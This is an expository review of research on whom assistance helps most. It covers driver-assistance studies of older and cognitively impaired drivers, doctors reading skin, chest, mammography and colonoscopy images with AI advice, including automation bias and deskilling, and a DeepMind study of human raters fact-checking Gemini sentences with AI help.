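Weaker drivers have more to gain from a collision warning, because stronger ones have often seen the danger already. Aksan, Sager and colleagues (2016), in *Forward Collision Warning*, recorded what drivers were doing when a warning came on four seconds before a collision. Older drivers were still accelerating at 38% of these warnings, compared with 23% for young and middle-aged drivers. Drivers with better vision, movement and cognitive function were more likely to be braking already. But drivers who are still accelerating also need more of the four seconds to respond, and the researchers suggest warning drivers earlier.

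Aksan, Sager and colleagues, members of the same group, used a driving simulator to test how much drivers gain from a lane warning (*Effectiveness of a Heads-Up Adaptive Lane Deviation Warning System*). The participants were 24 drivers aged 25 to 50 and 22 aged 66 to 87. The warning, designed with older drivers in mind, showed simple circles low in the driver's view of the road, yellow when the car began to drift and red when a tyre reached the line. They drove the same routes with and without warnings, and the researchers measured how long they took to correct each drift.

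Without warnings, the two age groups took about equally long to correct their drifts. With warnings, younger drivers did so 1.6 seconds sooner and older drivers 1.2 seconds sooner. One of the 24 younger drivers and five of the 22 older drivers were slower with the warnings. The researchers conclude that younger drivers benefited more, but results varied so much within each group that the 0.4-second difference is smaller than its standard error of about 0.5 seconds.

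The evidence on processing speed, how quickly a person takes in information and acts on it, is stronger. In the lane-warning experiment, processing speed accounted for about 12% of the variation in correction times without warnings and 36% with them. It still predicted performance with warnings after the researchers controlled for each driver's correction time without warnings. Drivers who processed information quickly made better use of the warnings, which seem to have widened the gap between them and slower drivers.

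Collision warnings have worked better for older drivers. Charness, Souders and colleagues (2020), in *Acceptance of Transportation Technologies by Aging Adults*, report that these warnings improved older adults' driving in a simulator, while lane departure warnings did not. Eby, Molnar and colleagues (2016), in *Use, perceptions, and benefits of automotive technologies among aging drivers*, reviewed 271 articles and found a similar result. In simulator studies of collision warnings, older participants responded to a threat as quickly as younger ones, even though they reacted more slowly in laboratory tests. They also drove more slowly and stayed further behind the car ahead, so the warnings may not fully explain the result.

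Assistance that works on a test track may also fail in ordinary driving. Eby and colleagues describe an experiment in which 24 drivers aged 60 and over and 24 aged 18 to 25 drove a closed course at night. Warnings before curves brought drivers closer to the appropriate speed, and the older group came closer to it than the younger. Two field tests gave curve warnings to 78 and 108 people during their daily driving and found no significant change in how they took curves. Neither test reported these results separately by age.

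### Help with crossing traffic

Tran Van, Berthelon and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of assistance systems allowing older drivers to intercept moving inter-vehicular space*, tested a driving aid for older drivers, who often misjudge gaps in traffic at intersections. In a virtual-reality simulator, 14 younger drivers (average age 26) and 14 older drivers (average age 73) crossed an intersection through a moving gap in a line of vehicles. A cursor showed where in the gap they would cross at their current speed, so they could tell whether to speed up or slow down. The cursor appeared either on a dashboard gauge or in the road scene, against the approaching traffic.

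With either display, drivers crossed nearer to the middle of the gap and varied their speed less in the last few seconds. The experiment shows little about crashes, because older drivers crashed in only six of 490 crossings and younger drivers in none. Real intersections are harder, since nobody marks the gap a driver should aim for.

Older drivers spent 62% of their time looking at the dashboard gauge, compared with 36% for younger drivers, which left them less time to watch the traffic. They did not seem to hold this against the gauge, rating their intention to use it at 4.0 out of 5, almost the same as the 4.1 they gave the display in the road scene. Younger drivers gave the two displays 2.2 and 2.9. Older drivers' ratings alone would therefore give designers little reason to choose the display that keeps drivers' eyes on the road.

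### Drivers with measured impairments

Few studies have tested driver assistance on people with a known cognitive impairment, and *Driving Assessment for Persons with Dementia* notes that little research covers its use to compensate for dementia. It cites one study in which drivers with dementia handled intersections worse with a navigation device, because following the instructions distracted them from driving.

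The most informative experiment concerns Parkinson's disease, which can impair memory and judgement as well as movement. In *Does in-vehicle automation help individuals with Parkinson's disease?* (2023), Giang, Zheng and colleagues had 45 people with the disease drive a Toyota Camry on real roads for about 45 minutes. The assistance was on for half of the route and off for the other half, and the order varied between drivers. It included lane keeping, lane departure warnings and blind-spot alerts, plus adaptive cruise control on the highway. A driver rehabilitation specialist sat in the car and counted errors such as drifting out of the lane or driving too fast or too slowly.

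With the assistance off, drivers who scored lower on the Montreal Cognitive Assessment, a short screening test, made more errors (correlation −0.45). With it on, the correlation was −0.16, too weak to distinguish from zero in a sample of this size. If the relationship does weaken that much, the assistance reduces errors among the lowest-scoring drivers. However, Giang and colleagues did not test whether the two correlations differed, and they describe the analysis as preliminary.

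Most of the benefit came from adaptive cruise control, which took over the task of holding the speed. On the highway, errors fell from 2.8 per driver to 1.7, and about two thirds of that reduction came from fewer instances of driving too slowly. On suburban roads, where cruise control was off, drivers made 7.2 errors with assistance and 6.8 without. The specialist set and activated the cruise control for the drivers, so the experiment does not show whether someone with a failing memory would remember how to start it or know when to.

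Everyday driving suggests that many older drivers would not use driver assistance. Wotring and Antin (2023), in *Detecting Early-Stage Dementia Using Naturalistic Driving*, recorded the trips of older drivers, some of whom had memory problems too mild for a diagnosis. Only three of the seven participants whose cars had lane centring used it, and only six of the 14 whose cars had adaptive cruise control used that. Neither system was active during or shortly before any of the recorded crashes or other dangerous events. Wotring and Antin judge that adaptive cruise control might have helped in six of ten such events, because the vehicle ahead had slowed or stopped.

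### Taking back control

A takeover request could be especially hard for weaker drivers, because the car hands over control just when the driving becomes difficult. *Age-related effects of executive function on takeover performance in automated driving* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2022) compared two groups of 35 drivers in a simulator, one aged under 35 and the other over 65. The car issued its request 100 metres before a stationary truck, which left four seconds to change lanes between moving cars. In one condition, drivers had been pressing a button whenever they heard a particular letter. After this task, the older drivers steered less steadily and changed lanes more cautiously than the younger ones.

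Drivers who steered more steadily also tended to have better executive function, the mental abilities used to update information, switch between tasks and suppress automatic responses. *Driving Behavior during Takeover Request of Autonomous Vehicle* cites work by Peng and Iwaki in which older drivers crashed more often after a takeover request.

Still, two meta-analyses cited in *Highly automated driving* (Schnebelen, Mars and colleagues, 2025) found that age explained only a small part of the differences in takeover performance. Schnebelen and colleagues also tested the memory, attention and coordination of 113 drivers aged 20 to 60, then put them in a simulated automated car. After about six minutes of reading a text on a side screen, the drivers had eight seconds to avoid a stationary vehicle while two faster cars approached in the next lane. A takeover counted as successful if the driver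 hit nothing.

Drivers succeeded more often if they had good spatial working memory, could follow a moving target accurately by hand, and drove more each year. The best model classified about 71% of drivers correctly. This is a modest result, since 59% of drivers crashed in the earlier study from which the researchers adapted the scenario, so predicting that everyone would crash would have been right 59% of the time in that study. However, drivers who were better at suppressing distractions crashed more, possibly because they concentrated so well on the reading that they were slow to switch back to the road.

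There is almost no evidence on how people with cognitive impairment take over from automation. *Conditionally Automated Vehicle Driving Performance Across Different Cognitive Groups* (Hajian, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested ten older drivers with normal cognition, ten who felt their cognition was declining, and seven with mild impairment or very mild dementia. Each driver took over four times in a simulator. The groups did not differ detectably in reaction time, steering or lane position, but with only seven impaired drivers the study could easily have missed a large difference.

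### What older drivers trust

Older drivers usually know which systems their cars have, but many have had little instruction in using them. *Older Drivers and Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (AAA Foundation, 2020) draws on LongROAD, a US study that recruited 2,990 drivers aged 65 to 79. Participants' reports of their cars' equipment mostly agreed with what inspectors found. Across the technologies, 49% of owners had worked out for themselves how to use them, 20% had learned from the dealer and 12% from the manual, while 13% had never learned. Drivers who learn to use lane keeping by trial and error may discover its limits only when it fails.

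Drivers who have assistance systems also don't always use them. *Prevalence and Use of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (St Louis, Eby and colleagues, 2022) analysed questionnaires from 2,374 LongROAD participants. The share with at least one system rose from 59% to 72% over three years, but at both times about a third said they always used their systems and nearly a quarter said they never did. These drivers were healthier, richer and better educated than older people in general, so the figures may well understate the difficulty for others.

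In England, older people's awareness of driver assistance falls with age. *Experiences of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems amongst Older Drivers* (Burridge, Edwards and colleagues, 2020), a NatCen Social Research review of 23 studies, reports that 77% of people aged 55 to 64 knew of at least one automatic system when shown a list, compared with 53% of those aged 75 and over. Older drivers worried about becoming over-reliant on assistance, but the review found no evidence that they did. This is only mildly reassuring, because the studies concerned drivers' experiences and attitudes, and people may not notice their own over-reliance.

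Older drivers tend to trust systems that leave them in control. In *Understanding Elderly Drivers’ Perception of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Biassoni and Gnerre (2024) reviewed 20 studies of people aged 60 and over and found that they generally preferred information and warnings to full automation of a task. Several studies reported distrust of automatic braking, which people considered intrusive or unreliable. In one experiment, more than half of the older participants pressed the brake themselves after the system had begun to brake. However, another study found that older people trusted automation more than people under 30 did. These findings are compatible if trust depends on what the system does.

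Older drivers seem to trust lane assistance too much and automatic braking too little. Among LongROAD participants whose cars had lane departure warning, 87% said it made them safer drivers, yet lane assistance prevented few crashes in the US data. Automatic braking, which many older people distrust, prevented far more, even among the oldest drivers. The comparison is rough because the surveys and crash studies cover different people, and owners may come to like whatever their cars have.

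Drivers with impairments may judge the value of intervention better than drivers without them. Burridge and colleagues found that older people with age-related impairments considered automatic systems more useful than those without impairments did. In a survey that Biassoni and Gnerre describe, healthy older people were less inclined to use active collision prevention than those with impaired vision. Both results suggest that people who notice they have lost an ability are more willing to accept a replacement for it. But someone whose memory or judgement is failing may not notice the loss, and Biassoni and Gnerre excluded studies of people with dementia.

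More trust does not necessarily lead to more use. In *Predicting Use of Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems in Older Drivers*, Hansen, Kiely and colleagues (2024) surveyed Australian drivers aged 65 and over and compared 790 who used the assistance in their cars with 32 who did not. Drivers with more positive attitudes were more likely to use the systems, but those with more trust were slightly less likely to, after adjustment for the other factors. The researchers nevertheless conclude that older drivers need to trust the systems in order to use them. The sample of 32 non-users is too small to firmly support either that conclusion or the negative estimate for trust.

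### Inexperience and mistaken beliefs

New drivers react quickly but have little practice at reading traffic, which affects how safely they take over when automation hands back control. In the studies that Schnebelen and colleagues review, novices regained control as quickly as experienced drivers but consistently did so less safely. Novices have trouble deciding what to do, and a louder or faster alert would not solve that.

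Experienced drivers can also be novices with a particular system. Eby and colleagues describe interviews with 184 drivers whose cars could steer them back into their lane, and 22% of them did not know that the car had the feature. Feature names also confuse drivers. Inspectors found voice control in about 44% of LongROAD participants' cars, but only about 20% of participants said they had it, perhaps because they confused it with a Bluetooth phone connection. These mistakes lead drivers to under-use features. Believing that the car has a function it lacks is more dangerous, for example when a driver mistakes a warning system for one that brakes.

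### Skill, protection and risk

Drivers can feel confident because they are skilled or because they know the car offers protection. According to the theory of risk compensation, people who feel safer take more risks, which cancels some or all of the benefit. The best-known evidence comes from a Munich taxi company that fitted some of its cars with anti-lock brakes, which let a driver keep steering while braking hard. In *Improved safety through technical measures?* (1994), Aschenbrenner and Biehl reported that these taxis crashed about as often as otherwise identical ones without the brakes. Observers who rode as passengers, without knowing which brakes a taxi had, saw drivers with anti-lock brakes turn more sharply and keep to their lanes less accurately.

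Skilled drivers do not always have better records on the road. In *On-the-road driving records of licensed race drivers* (1974), Williams and O'Neill compared licensed racing drivers in three US states with other drivers of the same age and sex. The racing drivers had more crashes and speeding violations. They may have driven more, and people who like risk may be more likely to take up racing, so the comparison cannot show that skill made them careless.

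The evidence on newer systems does not fit full risk compensation, in which drivers cancel the whole safety benefit by taking more risks. Eby and colleagues describe two field tests of forward collision warning, each with roughly 100 participants, a third of them in their sixties. People drove first with the system off and then for several weeks with it on. The warnings improved safety, and drivers did not do other tasks at the wheel more often. In their paper on lane warnings, Aksan and colleagues report that an independent evaluation of one of these field tests found no harmful adaptation in any age group, but they caution that its older participants may have been fitter than most. The large reductions in crashes with automatic emergency braking are also evidence against full compensation.

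Drivers may adapt more to protection they can feel. Anti-lock brakes change how a car responds whenever someone brakes hard on a wet road, so a taxi driver can learn how much more the car can handle. Emergency braking may not activate for months, which gives the driver little to adapt to. This would explain why the Munich trial and the newer results differ, although no study here tested it directly.

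Older drivers may still offset part of the safety benefit of assistance by taking more risk, though not necessarily recklessly. Liang (2023), in *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Older Drivers*, found that older people in cars with assistance braked hard less often than older people in an earlier study of cars without it. Over several weeks with the equipped cars, hard braking declined further, but sharp sideways movements became more frequent. Liang had found in other data that both were associated with crash risk. Some older drivers in the NatCen review, particularly women, said that adaptive headlights and navigation allowed them to drive more at night and on unfamiliar roads. They accepted some extra exposure to risk in return for mobility, which is one of the reasons for giving older people assistance.

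### Attention under partial automation

Partial automation can run for most of a journey, so drivers have far more opportunity to get used to it than to a system that acts only in emergencies. Reagan and colleagues lent cars to 20 volunteers and filmed them over a month (*Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, 2021). Drivers whose car combined adaptive cruise control with lane centring were more than twice as likely at the end of the month as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as taking both hands off the wheel or attending to something other than the road. The trial was too small to show whether weaker drivers' attention declined more than stronger drivers'.

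The AAA Foundation points out that automation frees attention drivers could use to scan the road for hazards, which would help people with little attention to spare. But it also cites research in which using a car's infotainment system was more mentally demanding for older drivers than for younger ones. If managing the automation is similarly demanding, it will give the least relief to the drivers who need it most.

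There is more direct evidence that older and impaired drivers use assistance too little than that they trust it too much. Giang and colleagues found slightly more speeding and more drifting towards the edge of the road with assistance on suburban roads, and considered complacency as a possible explanation. But the differences were small compared with the variation between drivers, and the researchers say their data cannot support that explanation.

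### What training changes

Training can improve how people use assistance, but it doesn't automatically correct their trust. Schnebelen and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which people with previous takeover training performed better. They also describe an experiment in which people who practised takeovers regained control faster than those who used written materials or a tutorial. But practice did not improve where people looked, and a driver who grips the wheel sooner without checking the next lane is not clearly safer.

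Practice can also raise confidence faster than ability. In *Young drivers' overestimation of their own skill* (1996), Gregersen randomly assigned 53 learner drivers to two kinds of short training on a slippery road. One group practised braking and avoiding obstacles as skilfully as possible. The other learned that its ability to do so in an emergency was limited and unpredictable. A week later, the group trained for skill rated its ability higher but performed no better.

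That experiment concerned trust in oneself, but trust in a machine carries the same risk. Biassoni and Gnerre report that older people's trust in automation tends to grow with use, and they recommend gradual introduction and training to encourage it. More trust would help a driver who leaves automatic braking switched off, but it could harm one who already expects lane departure warning to prevent most crashes. That driver needs to experience the system's failures as well as its successes, in a simulator or with an instructor.

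## Doctors reading scans with AI advice

Researchers can measure how much AI advice helps doctors by showing them medical images with and without it and checking their answers against a known diagnosis. Less experienced doctors often gain more from good advice, most clearly on skin images, but bad advice also misleads them more. However, among 140 radiologists reading chest X-rays, neither experience nor accuracy without AI reliably predicted who would gain.

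### Skin images and years of experience

In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020) recruited 302 people from 41 countries. More than half were board-certified dermatologists, and most of the others were dermatology trainees or general practitioners. The participants diagnosed batches of 28 magnified photographs of pigmented skin lesions, four for each of seven possible diagnoses, first alone and then with one of several kinds of assistance.

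The benefit depended on the kind of assistance. When people saw a neural network's probability for each of the seven diagnoses, their accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0%. Neither a single probability that the lesion was malignant nor a display of similar images with known diagnoses helped them choose among the seven diagnoses. The similar images also took more than three times as long to use as the seven probabilities, and people increasingly ignored the images.

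People with more years of experience tended to gain less from the seven probabilities, but the correlation was only −0.18. Experience therefore accounts for only about 3% of the variation in gains between people, which makes it a poor predictor of how much a particular doctor will gain. The true relationship may be stronger, because each person judged only about 11 images on average with each kind of assistance, so chance had a large effect on each person's measured gain.

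Experts also used the advice more selectively. They gained 13.4 percentage points on images where they had been unsure of their diagnosis, but nothing where they had been confident and were usually right. The least experienced people changed 26.0% of their diagnoses, compared with 14.7% for the experts, and tended to accept advice that contradicted them even when they felt confident.

With assistance, the average person was about as accurate as the network alone, which averaged 77.7% across the seven diagnoses. Much of the improvement could therefore have come from people deferring to the network. But people did add something collectively, because when Tschandl and colleagues combined several people's pooled diagnoses with the network's probabilities, accuracy reached 81.0%, compared with 76.9% for the network alone on the same images.

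### Regression to the mean

If Tschandl and colleagues had ranked people by their unaided scores instead of their experience, chance alone could have made the weakest seem to gain most. Suppose 100 equally skilled readers each have a 70% chance of diagnosing any scan correctly. Each reads 20 scans alone, and by luck the lower-scoring half averages about 62% and the upper half about 78%. They then read 20 more scans with an assistant that changes none of their answers. Luck now affects both halves equally, so both average about 70%, and the lower half seems to have gained 8 points while the upper half seems to have lost 8.

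This is regression to the mean. People selected for extreme scores tend to score closer to their usual level the next time. It misleads here because the same unaided score is used both to rank readers and as the baseline for their gain, so bad luck lowers both a reader's rank and their baseline.

Researchers can prevent this false gain by ranking readers on ten of the unaided scans and using the other ten as the baseline. In the example, both halves of the group then average 70% on the baseline scans and 70% with the assistant, so neither appears to improve. Ten scans measure skill less precisely than twenty, which makes any real link between skill and gain look weaker than it is, but researchers can correct for that statistically. They can also rank readers by something outside the test, such as years of practice, as Tschandl and colleagues did. Luck in the unaided round doesn't affect a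 reader's years of practice, so it can't explain their result in this way.

### Chest X-rays and measured skill

In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) analysed how 140 radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 patients. 107 of the radiologists worked for companies that read scans remotely, and each read 60 cases, half of them with AI. The other 33 came from a Vietnamese hospital group and read the same 60 cases both with and without AI, with two weeks between sessions. Radiologists estimated the probability, from 0 to 100, of each of 15 findings, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. The AI gave its own probabilities without explaining them. The researchers treated the average estimate of five chest specialists as the truth.

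One of their measures was discrimination, the chance that a radiologist gives a higher probability to a case with the finding than to a case without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. The table shows how much discrimination changed with AI for five groups of readings, ordered by the radiologist's unaided score.

| Unaided discrimination | Change with AI, same cases used twice | Change with AI, separate cases |
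|---|---|---|
| Lowest | +0.119 | −0.073 |
| Second lowest | +0.074 | +0.057 |
| Middle | +0.065 | +0.065 |
| Second highest | +0.018 | +0.022 |
| Highest | +0.001 | +0.033 |

When Yu and colleagues used the same cases to rank radiologists and to measure their unaided performance, the gain from AI advice fell steadily from the weakest group to the strongest. With separate cases, this pattern disappeared. The weakest group showed a loss, but its confidence interval ran from −0.196 to +0.044, so a gain is also possible. The result was the same on the researchers' main measure, the distance between a radiologist's estimate and the truth. Each extra point of unaided error seemed to bring 0.36 points of gain when they used the same cases twice, but with separate cases they could not distinguish the relationship from zero.

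Experience did not reliably predict who benefited from the AI either. Radiologists with six years' practice or less did not gain detectably more than the others, and neither specialising in chest imaging nor having used AI tools before made a reliable difference. But even after a correction for chance variation, the half who benefited more reduced their error by an average of 0.47 points, while the other half's error grew by an average of 0.36. Yu and colleagues recommend testing each radiologist with the AI before deciding whether to provide it.

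These results do not prove that weak and strong readers gain equally. The estimated relationship still pointed towards larger gains for weaker readers, and for three of the 15 findings it was statistically significant until the researchers corrected for testing so many. The average gain was also less than 0.1 points, when radiologists' unaided errors ranged from about 6 to 14. If an assistant hardly helps anyone, it cannot help weaker readers much more than stronger ones. Yu and colleagues also found that the better radiologists were still better with AI, so AI did not close the gap completely, but it could have narrowed it.

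Differences between the skin and X-ray studies may explain their different results. Tschandl and colleagues' participants ranged from people with less than a year's experience to specialists with more than ten years, and the network was about 14 points more accurate than the average participant. Yu and colleagues studied practising radiologists, and their AI was about as good as a board-certified radiologist. Under the gain model introduced earlier, weaker readers should benefit most when the assistant is right on many cases that they get wrong. Such cases were much more common with the skin images.

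### Deliberately wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested who resists bad advice by deliberately making some of it wrong. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks, which helps doctors decide what to do next. Each mammogram came with a rating supposedly from an AI system. The first ten ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The averages for experience below come from the trade report *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023).

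| Radiologists (average experience) | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (2.8 years) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (5.4 years) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (15.2 years) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's advice was correct, the three groups of radiologists did almost equally well. When it was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were right less than half the time, and the least experienced on only one mammogram in five. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow the AI when it rated a breast as more suspicious than it was.

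The accuracy gap between the groups therefore depends on how often the AI errs. In the second set, where 30% of the ratings were wrong, these figures imply an overall accuracy of about 62% for the inexperienced and 71% for the very experienced. If only 5% were wrong, the figures would be about 77% and 80%. This assumes radiologists would be no more likely to follow the AI's errors when errors are rare, though they might well be.

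Dratsch and colleagues grouped radiologists by experience, so regression to the mean cannot explain the result. But nobody read the mammograms without AI advice, so the experiment did not measure unaided accuracy or how much the advice changed accuracy. The inexperienced radiologists would probably have made some of the same mistakes alone.

In a smaller experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers judged 20 brain scans for aneurysms, bulges in an artery that can burst, once alone and once with AI. On some scans, the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there. Without AI, inexperienced and very experienced readers both correctly rated 63.3% of these scans as unremarkable. With the false alarms, the inexperienced readers' share fell to 23.3%, while the very experienced readers' share did not change. Since the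 two groups were equally accurate without AI, the difference came from how they handled the advice. However, each group made only 30 readings in each condition, and one or two suggestible readers could account for much of the drop.

In the skin study, people at every level of experience, including experts, were vulnerable to wrong AI advice. In a follow-up with 155 people, Tschandl and colleagues altered the network's probabilities to favour a wrong diagnosis, and the median gain of 9.5 points with normal advice became a loss of 6.3 points. In the X-ray study, radiologists' errors fell by 0.7 points when the AI's estimate was within 20 points of the truth and rose by 16.8 points when it was more than 80 points off. Such large AI errors were rare. They were also the AI's own mistakes on real cases, not altered advice, so some of these X-rays may have been hard to read.

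In *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, a news report from the Radiological Society of North America, Dratsch suggests showing radiologists how confident the system is in each rating. Tschandl and colleagues' results suggest that this would change behaviour, because people switched diagnoses more often when the network rated its own diagnosis as much more likely than theirs. But showing confidence helps only if the system is less confident when it is wrong.

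Experiments with planted errors show how people respond to bad advice, but not whether assistance does harm overall. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI support for diagnosis, treats findings from simulated reading experiments as signals to test further. It gives more weight to MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with AI support or to the usual reading by two radiologists. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual reading, gave no more false alarms and cut the reading work by 44%. These figures are for the screening programme as a whole, so they do not show which radiologists the AI helped.

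### Junior and senior readers with newer systems

The skin and X-ray studies used image classifiers of a kind developed by 2020, so their results show what such systems could do. *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* (2025) describes a newer system, PanDerm. In a test with 41 clinicians and the same seven diagnoses as in Tschandl and colleagues' study, PanDerm raised average accuracy from 69% to 80%. Clinicians with low competency improved by 17%, those with medium competency by 12% and those with high competency by 6%. If the clinicians were ranked by their unaided answers in the same test, that would exaggerate the difference between the groups. PanDerm alone scored 81%, so the assisted clinicians were again no more accurate than the AI.

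Reviews of skin diagnosis report that AI helps less specialised doctors most. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* (2026) cites a 2024 meta-analysis of 12 studies in which AI improved accuracy across clinician groups, most of all among doctors who were not dermatologists. *How is Artificial Intelligence Transforming the Skin Cancer Screening Pathway?* (2026) reports that AI raised sensitivity, the share of cancers that doctors catch, from 64.6% to 92.5% for generalists and from 84.2% to 86.3% for expert dermatologists.

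That would put generalists ahead of experts at catching cancer, but the generalists also raised more false alarms. Their specificity, the share of harmless lesions they correctly identify, fell by 6.3 percentage points, while experts' specificity held steady or improved. Suppose generalists examine 1,000 lesions, of which 50 are cancers. With AI they would catch about 14 more cancers and wrongly suspect about 60 more harmless lesions. Part of their gain therefore came from suspecting cancer more often. The extra false alarms may be acceptable for a patient who can easily see a specialist. All these studies used selected images, which may be clearer than those doctors see in a clinic.

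Evidence from radiology is less favourable to juniors. The meta-analysis *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures* (2026) found that junior doctors with AI still performed worse than seniors with AI after adjusting for the type of scan, though the difference was not significant without that adjustment. AI could still have helped juniors more than seniors without closing the gap between them. *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis* (2026), which covers a three-dimensional form of breast imaging, found no significant improvement with AI for either junior or senior radiologists. The pattern in skin diagnosis therefore does not automatically carry over to other scans.

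### What happens to unaided skill

Every gain so far is the difference between assisted and unaided accuracy, measured over a short period. If doctors come to depend on the AI, their unaided accuracy may fall, and the gain would then grow without any improvement in their assisted work. Colonoscopy offers a way to test this. An endoscopist searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma.

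Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had 27.6 years of experience on average. Once the centres had introduced AI, the date of each examination determined whether it was used. The researchers compared only examinations without AI, 795 from the three months before the introduction and 648 from the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points with a confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5.

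Patients were also slightly younger after the introduction, and more of them were men. Younger patients have fewer adenomas and men have more, but the decline remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas per examination barely changed, from 0.062 to 0.063, though these are rare enough that the study could have missed a difference.

The larger objections are that other things changed too. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 once examinations with AI are included. Busier or more tired endoscopists might find fewer adenomas, and new equipment often brings other changes in how a clinic works. Osmani also doubts that doctors with decades of experience could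 lose a skill in three months, and suggests they may only have changed their habits. For example, they may have started waiting for the AI to mark something, as an eye-tracking study found that endoscopists moved their eyes less across the screen when they had AI.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, interpret the decline as skill reallocation, in which doctors practise less what the tool does reliably and attend to other parts of the examination. They consider this safe only if hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when the AI fails. They propose regular practice with the AI off and separate records of performance with and without it. In a reply printed with the letter, Budzyń and colleagues say their study offers hypotheses rather than firm conclusions. They add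 that if exposure to AI does make doctors worse at working without it, randomised trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI, because endoscopists in the comparison group may be performing below their old level.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial of seven endoscopists who had performed 100 to 1,000 colonoscopies and six who had performed more. Each worked without AI, then with it, then without it again, and together they performed 5,013 examinations. The researchers counted the examinations in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

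| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| More experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the less experienced endoscopists improved with AI. After it was removed, neither group differed significantly from its starting level. The less experienced group still appeared better than at the start, but this difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for which endoscopist did each examination, so there is no clear sign that the group lost skill or learned from the AI. Three of its seven members did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, too few to show much about them individually. The phases also spanned about two years for this group, so ordinary practice could have improved their skill and hidden a loss.

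The two colonoscopy studies may both be right. Pedersen and colleagues point out that Budzyń and colleagues measured unaided work while endoscopists were still using AI on other days, whereas their own trial measured it after the AI had been removed. Endoscopists could quickly form a habit of waiting for the AI, then lose that habit once the AI is gone. The habit would then be less worrying for a doctor who stops using AI for good than for one who has it only on some days. Neither study shows that weaker doctors lose more skill, since the Polish endoscopists were all experienced and the Norwegian trial found no clear loss in either group.

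The Norwegian figures also show why experience is an unreliable measure of skill. The less experienced endoscopists found more polyps even before they had AI. They may have searched more carefully or overestimated the size of small polyps, and their patients differed somewhat. But if the detection rates are right, AI widened the gap in detection by helping the less experienced endoscopists, who were already detecting more.

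AI can also improve people's unaided skill when they are taught the cues it uses. Tschandl and colleagues noticed that their network gave unusual weight to the skin around one kind of precancerous lesion, where sun damage is a clue that doctors often miss. They taught 189 medical students to look for it. The students' accuracy on these lesions without AI advice rose from 32.5% to 47.3%. The students were tested right after the lesson, so the result does not show how long the improvement lasted.

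## Fact-checkers who improved with practice

Google DeepMind tested one pool of paid raters in three waves as they fact-checked single sentences written by its chatbot, Gemini. The raters became much more accurate without assistance between the first wave and the third. Seeing quotations that an AI assistant had found on the web raised their accuracy in the second wave but made no clear difference in the third. By then, also seeing the assistant's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. The results suggest that assistance helps less accurate fact-checkers more, but they compare the pool's average accuracy at different times, not weaker raters with stronger ones.

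### The task and the first wave

Jain and colleagues took 1,918 sentences from replies that Gemini gave real users in late 2023 and early 2024. In an example the researchers invented, a user asks why some lakes are green, the reply mentions phosphorus and nitrogen, and the rater must decide whether these elements act as fertilisers for algae. Raters saw the whole reply and could search the web. Three specially trained fact-checkers also judged every sentence, and the researchers treated their majority verdict as the truth.

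The AI fact-checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained on fact-checks written by people. It split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs and used the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of the remaining runs that agreed with that verdict, so it ranged from 0.5 to 1.

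In a 2024 talk, *Scalable Oversight*, Sophie Bridgers of Google DeepMind described this design as a sandwich. The raters are weaker fact-checkers than the AI, which is weaker than the experts. Because the experts supply the right answers, researchers can test whether raters and AI together come closer to those answers than either does alone.

In the first wave, 475 raters worked without assistance. Their individual verdicts were right on 75.1% of sentences, compared with 87.7% for the AI. A majority vote among several raters was right more than 80% of the time, still less often than the AI. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, the majority vote was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%.

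### Routing by confidence

Routing by confidence lets the AI decide the questions it is confident about and gives people the rest. Suppose that people receive a share *q* of the questions, and that on those questions they have accuracy *h* and the AI has accuracy *a*. Then

routed accuracy = the AI's overall accuracy + *q*(*h* − *a*).

Jain and colleagues sent people the 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower, which were 14.6% of the total (*q*). People were 10.8 percentage points more accurate than the AI on these sentences. This raised overall accuracy by 1.6 points, from 87.7% for the AI alone to 89.3%, a statistically significant improvement.

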